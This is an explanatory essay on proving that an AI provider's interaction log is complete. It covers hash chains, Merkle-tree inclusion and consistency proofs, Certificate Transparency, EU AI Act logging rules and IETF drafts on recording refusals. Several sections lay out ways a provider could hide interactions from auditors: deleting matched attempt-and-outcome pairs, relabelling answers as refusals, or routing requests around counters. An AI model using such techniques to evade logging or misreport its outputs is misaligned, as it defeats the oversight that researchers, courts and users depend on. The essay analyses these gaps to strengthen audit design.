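# Proving That an AI Provider Logged Every Interaction

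## Why an unaltered log can still be incomplete

An AI provider, a company that runs an AI model and answers requests to it, can keep a log of its interactions with people using a chat window and with its business customers' software. Each entry records one interaction, meaning a request and the resulting answer, refusal or error. People outside the company sometimes have to rely on this log. For example, a court may want to know what a chatbot told a user, and a safety researcher may want to know how often a model gave dangerous instructions. Cryptography gives them good ways to check that nobody has altered the entries, but much less help in finding out whether any are missing.

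A provider could answer 1,000 requests in one day and publish a log of only 993. If nobody alters the log after publication, every signature on it will verify, whichever seven interactions are missing. Losing seven at random, for example because a disk filled up, hardly matters for most purposes. But if those seven were the only times the model helped with something it should have refused, a researcher using the log would count no failures in 993 interactions, when the true figure is seven in 1,000.

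### Hashes, signatures, commitments and chains

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits, called a hash. The same data always produce the same hash, changing one character produces a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. Anyone who has recorded a document's hash can later check whether the document has changed.

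A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a secret key. Only that key can produce a valid signature, and the signer publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check that the signature fits that exact message. A valid signature on the provider's log shows that the provider vouches for these 993 entries, but it doesn't show whether there were others.

A commitment fixes a statement now so that its author can reveal it later. The provider joins a long random string r to a message m and publishes the hash H(r ‖ m), where ‖ means concatenation. Readers cannot work out m from the hash, because the random string stops them from hashing likely messages until one matches. The provider also cannot later find a different message that matches the hash. A provider can therefore commit to a private conversation without publishing it.

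A hash chain links entries in order. Write eᵢ for the i-th entry and hᵢ for the running hash after it. From a fixed starting value h₀, each step computes

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ).

The final value h₉₉₃ depends on every entry and on their order, so a single signature on it covers the whole day. Suppose the provider signs h₉₉₃ at midnight, a journalist saves a copy, and the provider then rewrites entry 500. That changes h₅₀₀ and, because each value feeds into the next, every value after it, so the recomputed final value no longer matches the journalist's copy. Deleting entry 500 or swapping it with entry 501 also causes a mismatch.

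The protection depends on the journalist, because the provider holds its own signing key and can always rebuild the chain over altered entries and sign the new ending. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) notes that, for signed, chained logs in general, successful verification cannot rule out a rewritten chain unless an independent party holds a checkpoint, meaning a copy of an earlier value.

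Checkpoints don't help detect the seven missing interactions. The logging software may have skipped them, or an employee may have removed them before any hash left the company. Either way, the provider computed its chain over 993 entries, and because it assigns the entry numbers itself, they run from 1 to 993 without a gap. If only those 993 requests had arrived that day, the provider would have published an identical file, so no calculation on the file can distinguish the two cases. Zhao develops this observation into a proof about any records that come only from the party under audit.

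Zhao also gives a constructed example. A law firm's AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by using software tools, here an email account) keeps a signed and chained log, and the log passes verification. It lists three emails with attachments to outside addresses. The firm's mail gateway, which every such email has to pass through, shows four from the agent's account. Zhao does not conclude that the log dropped an entry, because the gateway's record proves that a fourth email went out but not who sent it. The agent may have sent it by a route that its log never covered, or a person may have used the same account.

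### Integrity, occurrence and completeness

A reader might want a log to have three separate properties. Integrity means that nobody has changed, removed or reordered entries since the provider wrote them. Occurrence means that the events in the log happened. Completeness means that every interaction within a stated scope has an entry.

Financial auditors have long distinguished between occurrence and completeness. Both appear in ISA 315, the international standard on identifying the risk that accounts are wrong. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, explains that auditors test them in opposite directions. To test occurrence in a sales ledger, the auditor picks entries and traces them back to invoices, dispatch notes and customer orders to check that the sales happened. To test completeness, the auditor starts with customer orders and traces them forward to check that each one reached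 the ledger.

An auditor could trace all 993 log entries back to real conversations without finding the seven missing ones. Tracing forward, from requests to log entries, could reveal them, but it requires a list of requests from a source other than the log. With such a list, a random sample of 100 of the day's 1,000 requests would include at least one of the seven about 52% of the time. In accounting, the forward test is possible because a company's customers and suppliers keep their own records. Zhao notes that an AI agent's log has no such independent counterpart by default.

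Knowing the right total is not enough either. A provider that left seven of 1,000 exchanges out of its log could add seven harmless invented ones. The log would then have the right length and perfect integrity but fail on both occurrence and completeness. Zhao therefore wants the log and an independent record compared in both directions, action by action. Auditors also treat accuracy separately, since an entry may exist and still misreport what the model answered.

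### What "every interaction" covers

Whether a log is complete depends on what its keeper committed to recording. Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable only when someone has specified the policy and its version, the actions and period that the claim covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The law firm in the constructed case says that "a person approves every external email". Rewritten to meet Zhao's definition, this becomes the narrower, checkable claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of a particular policy.

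"We log every interaction" needs the same treatment, and there is a good deal to decide.

| Event | What the scope has to settle | Who sees it besides the provider |
|---|---|---|
| API call (a request from a customer's software) | Whether it counts on arrival or only once the model has run | The business customer |
| Chat turn | Whether an entry covers one turn or a whole conversation | The user |
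| Refusal | Whether a request counts if a filter stops it before the model | The user or customer |
| Error | Whether a half-finished answer counts | The user or customer, perhaps only as an error message |
| Regenerated answer | Whether the discarded version keeps its own entry | The user |
| Deleted chat | Whether anything remains in the log after deletion | The user, who may have kept no copy |
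| Agent's tool call | Whether each step counts or only the original instruction | Whoever runs the tool or service |
| Provider's internal use | Whether staff use and testing fall under the claim at all | Often nobody |

*VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a system for verifiable chat transcripts, points out that chat users can regenerate answers, edit earlier prompts and delete messages, which makes it unclear what the "true" history of a conversation is. When a user asks for a new answer, the proposed system keeps the original and records the new one as a separate branch. When a user deletes a conversation, the system replaces it with a deletion marker that preserves a cryptographic trace of the earlier state. Some rule like this seems necessary, because otherwise a provider could explain any gap as a user's deletion and nobody could contradict it.

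Agents make the problem worse, since one instruction may set off a long series of model calls and tool calls. A log with a single entry for the instruction could be a complete list of user requests and still omit an email the agent then sent. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI systems share, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. That may well be right about what investigators need, but it also makes completeness harder to establish, because the log would also have to cover what people did around the model.

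If the provider with 993 entries promised to log every request that reached its servers that day, answered or not, then the seven missing requests are omissions. But the same log would be complete if the provider had promised to log only requests that the model answered and all seven had timed out. Because a provider can make a claim of completeness true by narrowing its scope enough, it makes sense to check the scope before examining any proof.

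### Who might check, and what each can see

A user knows only their own conversations. If the log lets users look up entries, a user whose exchange is missing could notice the gap if they check. A business customer can check more easily because its software can count the requests it sends and keep copies of the answers, but this covers only its own traffic. Safety evaluators, the outside researchers who test models for dangerous behavior, know every test request they made. They would most like to measure ordinary use, but they know only what the provider chooses to share about it.

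The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, and gave new powers to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises certain AI systems. Its remit includes, with some exceptions, systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Office may order such a company to provide access to its systems, explain them, and retain the data needed to assess compliance. It may also inspect premises and appoint outside auditors, and a company that answers a request with incomplete information can be fined. National bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation through the market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that enforce the Act. These powers are strong where records exist, but they help much less with a conversation that the logging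 software never recorded, unless it left a trace in another system that an inspector thinks to examine.

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The logging must be able to record events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after it goes on the market, and monitoring its operation by the organizations that use it. Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, and these include the start and end of each use and the input data that led to a match. The article therefore requires that systems be able to log relevant events, but it does not require an entry for every interaction, and, as Zhao points out, it does not specify which records would settle a given claim.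 Standards may eventually specify some of this. By late September 2026, an international standard on AI system logging had reached its final draft and a European one was awaiting approval.

The amending regulation, dated 8 July 2026, also postponed these duties. The part of the Act that contains Article 12 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same two dates. Systems already on the market before those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its use or the product it is part of, so a general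 chatbot is not automatically high-risk, and the provider in the example might have no duty to keep a log under Article 12.

Courts began using chat records before these dates. The Washington Post counted 12 legal cases that had used chat histories, according to *Your AI chats could be used in court* (Bradbury, 2026). In February 2026, a federal court in New York ordered Bradley Heppner, who faced securities fraud charges, to hand over defense notes he had drafted with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, according to *What You Tell Your AI Could End Up In Court* (Arshad, 2026). Xing and colleagues describe a criminal case, *United States v. Rinderknecht*, in which an affidavit cited the defendant's questions to ChatGPT as evidence of intent. They also describe two civil suits, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI*, in which the plaintiffs submitted conversation records as evidence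 that the product was defective.

A missing entry would do the most damage in the civil suits, because the company that keeps the log is also the defendant. Xing and colleagues write that in all three cases, the authenticity of the records rested on ordinary means such as seized devices, later admissions or the assumption that nobody had tampered with the platform's logs. The provider alone controls how it stores and presents the chat history, so an opposing party who receives chats from it has no reliable way to tell whether any were left out.

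## How a transparency log works and what its proofs establish

Website owners once had much the same problem with certificates that litigants now have with chat records. When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site sends a certificate, a file in which a company called a certificate authority (CA) vouches that a public key belongs to the bank's domain name. The browser accepts the certificate if its signatures lead back to an authority the browser already trusts. Treitz (2026) points out in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* that there are hundreds of these root authorities and that each is a single point of failure. A bank could not tell whether an authority it had never dealt with had issued a certificate in its name, because only that authority had a list of the certificates it had issued.

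In 2011, attackers compromised a reseller of the certificate authority Comodo and then DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, which began issuing malicious certificates. Someone who holds such a certificate and can intercept a connection can pose as the real site and read whatever the visitor sends. The same year, three Google engineers, Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper, began work on a public record of certificates. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, 2012), a first draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, already defined the two proofs explained below. Google launched the first log in March 2013. Three months later, *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) set out the specification that browsers still follow. Its stated goal is "publicly auditable, append-only, untrusted logs of all issued certificates", where "untrusted"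 means that outsiders should be able to catch a log operator who cheats.

Besides the CA and the browser, the system involves log operators and monitors. Log operators, which include browser vendors and some CAs, keep public lists of certificates. Monitors download those lists and look for certificates that should not have been issued.

### From submission to a place in the log

Suppose the owner of a small shop's website orders a certificate. The CA checks that the applicant controls the domain and then prepares a precertificate, which has the same contents as the eventual certificate plus a marker that makes browsers refuse it. The CA signs the precertificate and sends it to two or more logs. Once it has signed, the CA is as much at fault for a precertificate that names the wrong owner as it would be for a finished certificate with the same error.

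Each log checks that the signatures lead back to a root authority on its published list, and rejects the submission if they don't. This keeps out spam and ensures that every entry has an accountable issuer. The log then immediately returns a signed certificate timestamp, a receipt that identifies the log and gives the time. The log's signature also covers the certificate's contents, so nobody can attach the receipt to a different certificate.

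The certificate is not yet in the log. The timestamp is the operator's promise to add it within a fixed period, the maximum merge delay, which Treitz gives as typically up to 24 hours. This delay lets the operator add entries in batches. The CA copies the timestamps into the final certificate, which the shop can use without waiting for the next batch. Some time in the next day, the operator appends the batch of new certificates to a hash tree and signs a new tree head, which contains the time, the number of entries and the hash at the root of the tree.

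When a customer visits the shop, the browser verifies the CA's signature and the signatures on the timestamps, using the logs' public keys, which it already holds, for the latter. It does not check that the log contains the certificate. Treitz examined the documentation of the major browsers, tested them, and found that none makes this check itself, for reasons of privacy and efficiency. Querying a log about one certificate would reveal to the log's operator which site the user was visiting. The browser therefore relies on the operator's promise to add the certificate, and someone else has to find out if the operator breaks it. Chrome, for instance, sends a random selection of timestamps to an auditor run by Google, but only from users who opt in.

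A monitor fetches the log's current tree head, verifies the signature, downloads all the entries, rebuilds the tree and compares its root with the signed one. When a new tree head appears, it fetches the new entries and checks again. Anyone can run a monitor, and companies sell monitoring to domain owners, who get an alert when a certificate with their name turns up. Only the domain owner can say whether they ordered a given certificate. Laurie and colleagues state that logs do not detect bad certificates themselves. If the log operates correctly, though, a bad certificate can be in use for at most the merge delay before it is open to inspection.

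### A tree with eight entries

The hash chain in the previous section can fix a list of entries, but it is inefficient for checking a single entry. To prove that entry 500 is covered by a chain's final hash, the provider has to hand over the running hash before it and every entry after it. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, allows the same proof with far less data.

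A log with eight certificates, numbered 0 to 7, hashes each certificate to form a leaf, hashes neighboring leaves together in pairs, and keeps hashing the results in pairs until a single hash remains.

```
                     root 0–7
                   /          \
              0–3                4–7
            /     \            /     \
         0–1      2–3       4–5      6–7
        /   \    /   \     /   \    /   \
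       0     1  2     3   4     5  6     7
```

Write d₂ for the contents of entry 2, L₂ for its leaf, and N(2–3) for the node over entries 2 and 3. H is the hash function SHA-256, which produces 32 bytes. Then

L₂ = H(0x00 ‖ d₂)

N(2–3) = H(0x01 ‖ L₂ ‖ L₃)

and so on up to the root, R₈ = H(0x01 ‖ N(0–3) ‖ N(4–7)). The prefixes 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes that keep leaves and nodes apart. Without them, somebody could take the two hashes under a node, present them as the contents of an entry, and get a valid proof for a certificate that never existed.

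Most logs do not have a number of entries that is a power of two. The rule is then to put the largest power of two smaller than the total on the left and the rest on the right, and to repeat this on each side. When the log above had only six entries, its tree had 0–3 on the left and 4–5 on the right, so its root was

R₆ = H(0x01 ‖ N(0–3) ‖ N(4–5)).

The number of entries alone determines the shape of the tree, so the operator has no freedom to rearrange it.

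### The inclusion proof for entry 2

A verifier has a copy of certificate 2 and a signed tree head that gives the size as 8 and the root as R₈. To prove that the certificate is in the tree, the log sends its position and three hashes: L₃, N(0–1) and N(4–7). The verifier works up the tree:

1. Hash the certificate to get its leaf: L₂ = H(0x00 ‖ d₂).
2. Add the neighboring leaf: N(2–3) = H(0x01 ‖ L₂ ‖ L₃).
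3. Add the node to the left: N(0–3) = H(0x01 ‖ N(0–1) ‖ N(2–3)).
4. Add the node to the right: R₈ = H(0x01 ‖ N(0–3) ‖ N(4–7)).

Entry 2's position determines whether each supplied hash goes on the left or the right when the hashes are combined. If the final hash equals the root in the tree head, the entry is in the tree. To fake the proof for a certificate that isn't in the tree, the operator would have to find two different inputs with the same hash.

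The verifier never sees the other seven entries, only hashes that cover them. For certificates this only saves bandwidth, but for a log of private conversations it would also help protect privacy. If each entry were a commitment of the kind described earlier, a user could check that their own conversation was in the tree without learning anything about other people's.

### The consistency proof from six entries to eight

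Suppose a monitor saved the tree head when the log had six entries, and the operator now presents a new one for eight. To let the monitor check that the first six entries are unchanged, the operator sends three hashes: N(4–5), N(6–7) and N(0–3).

The monitor first rebuilds the old root, H(0x01 ‖ N(0–3) ‖ N(4–5)), and compares it with the R₆ it saved. It then computes N(4–7) = H(0x01 ‖ N(4–5) ‖ N(6–7)), uses that to compute the new root, H(0x01 ‖ N(0–3) ‖ N(4–7)), and compares the result with the R₈ in the new tree head. Both calculations use the same N(0–3) and N(4–5), which together cover exactly the first six entries. So if both roots match, the new tree contains the same six entries in the same order, followed by two more.

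If the operator had replaced entry 1 in the meantime, N(0–3) would be different in the new tree. The old value would reproduce only R₆ and the new value only the new root, so the proof would fail with either. Deleting an entry would fail in the same way, because it shifts every later entry by one place.

### What the proofs cost

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to an inclusion proof. At 2³⁰ entries, a little over a billion, the proof has 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. By Laurie and colleagues' bound, a consistency proof for a log of that size has at most 31 hashes. An inclusion proof for any entry in the provider's log of 993 interactions would need at most ten hashes, or 320 bytes.

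The idea predates Certificate Transparency, since Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach proposed a "history tree" for logs that reveal tampering in 2009. Laurie and colleagues describe their own tree as essentially the same except in how it handles sizes that are not powers of two. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) cites Crosby and Wallach's result that a log of 80 million events needs only 3 KB of proof. Zhang also built a similar log for AI agents running on a person's own computer. At 10,000 entries, its inclusion proofs take 448 bytes, which is the 14 hashes expected for a log of that size. Proof size is therefore a weak reason for an AI provider to object to a transparency log.

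### What the proofs leave open

| | Inclusion proof | Consistency proof |
|---|---|---|
| What the verifier must already have | The entry and a tree head | An earlier tree head and a later one |
| What it establishes | This entry is at this position under this tree head | Every entry under the earlier head is unchanged under the later one |
| What it leaves open about the entries | Whether their contents are true | Whether anyone can still download them |
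| What it leaves open about the log | Whether other people have the same tree head | Whether the earlier head left anything out |

Neither proof can reveal that an entry was never submitted. If a CA had issued another certificate between numbers 4 and 5 without submitting it to the log, every hash in the eight-entry tree would be the same. The provider in the running example could put its 993 interactions into a tree, give each user involved a valid inclusion proof, and publish tree heads at noon and midnight with a valid consistency proof between them. These proofs would not cover the seven missing interactions, which have no leaves in the tree.

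The tree also has no short proof that an entry is absent. Its entries are in order of arrival, so establishing that a conversation is missing requires going through all of them. If a user asks for an inclusion proof and doesn't get one, an outsider can't tell whether the provider failed to log the conversation or the conversation never took place, unless the user has something signed showing that the provider was obliged to log it. With certificates, the signed timestamp serves this purpose. Laurie and colleagues treat a timestamp that still has no matching entry after the merge delay as evidence that the log has malfunctioned.

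Zhang does claim that the system's log is complete, but bases the claim on a kernel rather than on the tree. The kernel is a trusted layer of software through which agents on the computer act. It refuses any action an agent has no permission for and records the ones it allows. If the kernel works as described and agents cannot get around it, every action within its control has an entry. Zhang states this condition explicitly. The design does not defend against someone with full administrative access to the machine, who could stop the kernel, edit the stored records and build a new tree over them. Assuming that nobody with that access will tamper with the log is reasonable when the worry is an unreliable agent on one's own laptop, but much less reasonable in a provider's data center, where the provider has that access and is the party under examination.

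### Why certificates get logged at all

Certificate Transparency deals with missing entries by making unlogged certificates useless. Laurie and colleagues require browsers to reject any certificate without a valid timestamp from a log. Under the policies that Treitz collected for Chrome, Firefox and Safari, a certificate needs two timestamps, or three if it is valid for more than 180 days, and they must come from at least two operators. Each browser accepts timestamps from only seven or eight operators.

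Browsers introduced the rule gradually. Chrome first applied it in 2015 to newly issued Extended Validation certificates, which involve stricter identity checks. In June 2016 it added all new certificates from Symantec, a large CA that had issued 187 certificates without the domain owners' knowledge, and in April 2018 it extended the rule to every new certificate. Firefox did not enforce it on desktop computers until February 2025. The hash tree and both proofs had been in public use since 2013, but CAs had to log their certificates only because browsers refused unlogged ones.

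Self-interest is enough to keep the log complete. Browsers refuse unlogged certificates, so a CA that issues a fraudulent certificate for the bank's domain has to log it for it to work, and the bank's monitor can then find it within about a day. Honest site owners also want their certificates logged, because they would otherwise lose their visitors.

In Certificate Transparency, completeness means only that every certificate an enforcing browser accepts comes with promises from log operators to publish it. Any number of unlogged certificates may exist outside this definition, and some may work with software that does not check for timestamps. Treitz analyzed the protocol with Tamarin, an automated tool for proving properties of security protocols, and found that it identifies the CA behind a fraudulent certificate as long as the logs are honest. But a log operator that colludes with the CA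 can sign the timestamp and then hide the entry from monitors.

People who propose the same machinery for AI can easily miss this division of labor. The bank's monitor compares the log with the bank's own orders and looks for entries the bank did not order. A researcher who has the provider's 993 entries is worried that others are missing. Copying the tree, the proofs and the monitors from Certificate Transparency would give the researcher very good tools for finding extra entries, but it would leave out the browser, which is the part that deals with missing ones.

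### Certificates that cannot exist outside a log

A newer design, Merkle Tree Certificates, ties validity to logging more tightly. It was motivated by size, because quantum computers may one day break the signatures in current certificates, and the replacements are much larger. According to the IETF draft *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, July 2026), a signature can take as little as 64 bytes today but takes 2,420 bytes under ML-DSA-44, one of the quantum-resistant schemes. At that size, a certificate with its CA's signature and two timestamps would carry 7,260 bytes of signatures. According to Tech Times' *Post-Quantum TLS Certificates* (2026), the larger messages would break roughly 5 percent of connections.

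Today a CA signs a certificate and then sends it to a log. In the new design, as Benjamin and colleagues put it, "the CA certifies information by logging it". The process runs as follows:

1. The CA checks the applicant and adds an entry to a log that the CA itself keeps.
2. It signs the root of the tree, or of a section of the tree, and thereby certifies every entry underneath.
3. It sends the new state of the log to cosigners, independent parties that check that the log has only grown and add their own signatures.
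4. It assembles the certificate from the site's details, an inclusion proof and the signatures on the root.

The browser then does the calculation shown above for entry 2. It hashes the site's details into a leaf, combines the leaf with the hashes in the proof, and checks that the signatures are valid for the resulting root. A certificate with no entry in the tree has no path to a signed root, so it fails the check. The log entry comes before the certificate, so there is no promise to log it later and no merge delay. ISRG, the nonprofit behind the free certificate authority Let's Encrypt, points out that a single signature covers a whole batch. According to transparency.dev, a site about transparency logs, a CA that signs a root is stating that it has issued everything under it, so it cannot disown an entry later.

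The CA in this arrangement keeps the log of its own activity, just as an AI provider would. Benjamin and colleagues therefore say that the CA's signature is not enough. It proves that an entry came from the CA, but a dishonest CA could show different versions of the log to different people or withhold some entries. They recommend that browsers also require signatures from several cosigners. These may include witnesses, which only compare tree heads, and mirrors, which keep a full copy of the log. A browser that requires a mirror's signature will reject a certificate if the CA never disclosed its entry to any mirror, because the CA cannot get the signature without doing so. Software that does not require transparency can still accept the CA's signature alone.

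Without mirrors, a CA could build a consistent tree and refuse to hand over entry 5. The consistency proofs would still pass, because they use only hashes, but monitors would know that entry 5 exists and that they have not seen it. Since a certificate's serial number contains its position in the log, browsers could revoke that position without learning what was there. Withholding an entry therefore leaves a detectable gap, unlike never logging it. If the AI provider had logged all 1,000 interactions and refused to release seven, the researcher would know that seven were missing and could at least report that the number of failures lay between zero and seven. Because the provider logged only 993, the researcher cannot tell from the tree that any are missing.

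Several organizations are preparing to use the design. Let's Encrypt chose it in a roadmap dated 3 June 2026 and has since announced a contract worth more than €1 million from the Sovereign Tech Agency to build a CA for it by the end of 2027 (Let's Encrypt, 2026). Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the web's infrastructure, presents another CA in *Building a post-quantum certificate authority with Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026). Zorz (2026) reports in *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027* that Cloudflare has applied for inclusion in four root programs, the lists of authorities that browsers and operating systems trust. Apple runs one such program, and Ivezic reports in *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI* (2026) that it committed to the design in September, with rules on three cosignatures and seven-day validity. For now,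 ordinary websites still depend on signed timestamps.

### Who would refuse an unlogged answer?

For an AI log to have the same effect, someone would have to refuse answers that come without evidence of logging, as browsers do with certificates. It is hard to see who would do this in an ordinary chat, because a reader can use a chatbot's answer immediately, even if it is never logged, whereas a certificate is useless to its holder until other people's browsers accept it.

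A provider could attach an inclusion proof or a signed timestamp to each answer, and the chat app could refuse to display answers without one. But the provider usually owns the app and could turn off the check for answers it wanted to hide. An independent app would be better, but its users would have little reason to want the check. Rejecting an unlogged certificate protects a web visitor from possible fraud, while rejecting an unlogged answer only deprives a chatbot user of the answer. If the seven missing interactions were cases where the model helped with something dangerous, the people who asked for that help probably preferred to stay out of the log. The people who would want those interactions logged, such as the researcher or a later victim, were not in the conversation and so could not reject the unlogged answers.

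Problems are also easier to detect with certificates than with AI conversations. A site shows every visitor the same certificate for as long as it is valid, so one careful visitor among thousands may be enough to expose a problem, whereas most AI answers are shown to one person, once. A log of certificates can also be entirely public, but a monitor that downloaded a log of hashed conversations could only count them and check the tree, not read them.

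The comparison works better where an answer must pass through another system before it takes effect. A business customer's software could discard responses that lack a valid timestamp. The law firm's mail gateway from the earlier example could hold any email from the agent's account unless it came with proof that the agent's instruction was in a log. In both cases, a machine outside the provider's control checks the output before it is used, as a browser does with certificates.

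If courts refused to admit chat transcripts that were missing from the provider's log, the provider would have a new reason to leave conversations out, because a plaintiff suing the provider could not use an omitted conversation as evidence.

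## The view that the provider's own bookkeeping can show completeness

A provider can improve its own records without anyone else's agreement. Certificate logging needed browsers to refuse unlogged certificates, but a provider can install a hash-chained log of its interactions this week. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) offers an open-source Python library for tamper-evident records of how an organization trained, approved and deployed a model, and describes the integration effort as minimal. In one of the paper's scenarios, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and the bank later has to search configuration files, experiment trackers and emails to find out which version of the model was live and who approved it. The bank has nothing to hide, and it can itself create the better records it needs.

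Careful self-recording also catches ordinary causes of missing entries, such as crashed servers, and exposes anyone who edits the log later. It commits the provider to an account of events before a dispute begins. If the provider gives the log's root hash to an outsider every night, it can't respond to a lawsuit in March with a more favorable version of January's log, and in January it didn't know which conversation would matter.

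A good log of this kind may satisfy much of what regulators and auditors currently ask for. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) compares 11 sets of rules and standards, including the EU AI Act and the payment card industry's security standard, and identifies 11 categories of requirement that recur in all or most of them, such as automatic logging, timestamps and protection against tampering. Completeness is not a category of its own, although one set of auditing criteria quoted in the paper includes a "complete and chronological record" of user actions and system responses.

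### One outcome for every attempt

Some proposals add an arithmetic check, which they call the completeness invariant. Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, was responding to an incident in January 2026, when, by Kamimura's account, the chatbot Grok generated millions of harmful images while its provider claimed that its moderation was working. Outsiders couldn't check whether the system had refused anything. The proposal uses SCITT, an IETF design in which a "transparency service" keeps an append-only log of signed statements. It works as follows:

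1. When a request arrives, and before any safety check, the provider's system signs an ATTEMPT record with an identifier, the time and a hash of the prompt.
2. The system runs its safety checks and, if the request passes, the model.
3. The system signs one outcome record that contains the attempt's identifier: GENERATE for an answer, DENY for a refusal or ERROR for a failure.
4. The provider registers the records with the transparency service, which returns an inclusion proof for each.

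An auditor then checks that

attempts = answers + refusals + errors

and that each outcome belongs to exactly one attempt. An attempt without an outcome means that the logging is incomplete or the request is still in progress. An outcome without an attempt points to a logging failure or a fabricated record. The transparency service does not run this check itself.

*Verifiable AI Provenance (VAP) Framework and Legal AI Profile (LAP)* (Yamakawa, 2026) applies the same rule to AI services for lawyers, with separate counts for legal questions, document drafting and fact-checking.

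Both proposals are individual Internet-Drafts, not IETF standards. Such drafts are working documents that people submit on their own behalf, and they expire after six months unless renewed. Kamimura's draft was still active after a revision on 24 October 2026, but Kamimura knew of no outside implementation and no court, regulator or auditor that had accepted such records. The legal draft, which the IETF lists under the company AILEX, expired in September 2026. According to Yamakawa, AILEX had been using the invariant experimentally in its own product, without the external timestamps that the draft also requires.

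### Deleting both halves

Suppose the provider's 1,000 attempts led to 940 answers, 50 refusals and 10 errors, and it wants to hide seven of the answers.

| What the provider does | Attempts | Answers | Refusals | Errors | Does the check pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 1,000 | 940 | 50 | 10 | Yes |
| Deletes seven answers but keeps their attempts | 1,000 | 933 | 50 | 10 | No, seven attempts have no outcome |
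| Deletes seven answers and their attempts | 993 | 933 | 50 | 10 | Yes |
| Relabels seven answers as refusals | 1,000 | 933 | 57 | 10 | Yes |
| Relabels seven answers as errors | 1,000 | 933 | 50 | 17 | Yes |

The invariant catches the deletion in the second row. It would also catch a crash that happened after the system saved an attempt but before it saved the outcome. But if A = G + D + E, then A − k = (G − k) + D + E for any k, so a provider can delete any number of matched pairs without violating the invariant. The check compares the provider's records with each other, not with the requests that arrived.

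Kamimura acknowledges this in the October revision: "removing an ATTEMPT together with its Outcome preserves the invariant". To detect the removal, an auditor needs a commitment to the full set of records, such as the transparency service's log. This works if the provider registered all 1,000 pairs and later handed over 993, but not if it never registered the seven, because then the service's log doesn't contain them either. Kamimura writes that "An AI system that bypasses logging entirely cannot be detected by this mechanism alone." The January revision had claimed that recording attempts before the safety check "prevents selective logging". Kamimura withdrew that wording in the October revision, which claims only that registered attempts without outcomes become visible.

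Yamakawa's draft is less consistent. It calls the invariant a mathematical guarantee and argues that once an outside service has timestamped the log's root hash, nobody can feasibly present a subset of events that still satisfies the invariant. The third row of the table is a counterexample if the provider deletes the seven pairs before the timestamp. Elsewhere, the draft accepts that an insider could suppress events before that point, or invent errors to cover for real outcomes. It suggests comparing the counts with other logs, such as the web server's list of requests. That would probably expose a single employee who can edit only one system, but a provider that wants to deceive an auditor also controls the web server.

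Relabeling rows makes the log inaccurate but not incomplete, because it leaves no interaction out. Relabeling answers as refusals may suit the provider better than deleting them, because it makes the model look more cautious than it was. Hashing does not protect against this. In an experiment discussed later, a hash chain containing 28 false records still passed verification.

### Numbers that the provider assigns

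Sequence numbers can reveal a missing entry, since the absence of entry 412 would leave a gap between 411 and 413. *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* (Kamimura, 2026), another individual draft, last revised in July, recommends them for detecting gaps. It also suggests UUIDv7 identifiers, which sort by time but do not run consecutively, so a missing one leaves no gap. The draft's main remedy for incompleteness is the pair of hash-tree proofs from Certificate Transparency, neither of which can reveal an entry that nobody submitted.

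The provider's 993 entries show no gap because it numbered them only after deciding what to keep. The prototype in Beshane (2026), *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, logs each decision to allow or block an AI request and assigns the next number as it saves the record. After a restart, it won't open a log whose numbers don't run from 0 to N − 1 without a break. This check detects a record that disappeared from storage, but it can't detect a request that bypassed the software, because that request never got a number. Beshane explicitly excludes such bypasses from the threats the prototype defends against.

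The numbers become much more useful if the provider has to assign and disclose each one before the model answers. Suppose the provider tells a user that their request is number 412, without yet knowing how the model will respond, and the model then gives dangerous help. If the provider deletes the entry, the log has a gap. If it gives number 412 to another request, two users hold the same number, and if it renumbers the log, every later user holds a number that no longer matches the log.

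However, the provider knew the prompt before issuing a number, so it could have routed a suspicious request around the counter. It could also cut off the end of the sequence. If the seven interactions were the last of the day, numbers 994 to 1,000, the log would end at 993. The provider therefore also needs to publish a closing total before it chooses what to keep. The disclosed numbers help only if someone compares them with the log, which is the idea behind giving users numbered receipts.

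Kamimura's rule that an attempt record must exist before the safety check resembles early numbering, but it lacks the disclosure. The provider creates the record on its own machines, and outsiders learn of it only through registration. Registration happens about once a day in the most basic deployment Kamimura describes and within seconds in the strictest. With daily registration, an auditor has only the provider's word that it recorded the attempt before it saw the answer.

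### A timestamp from outside

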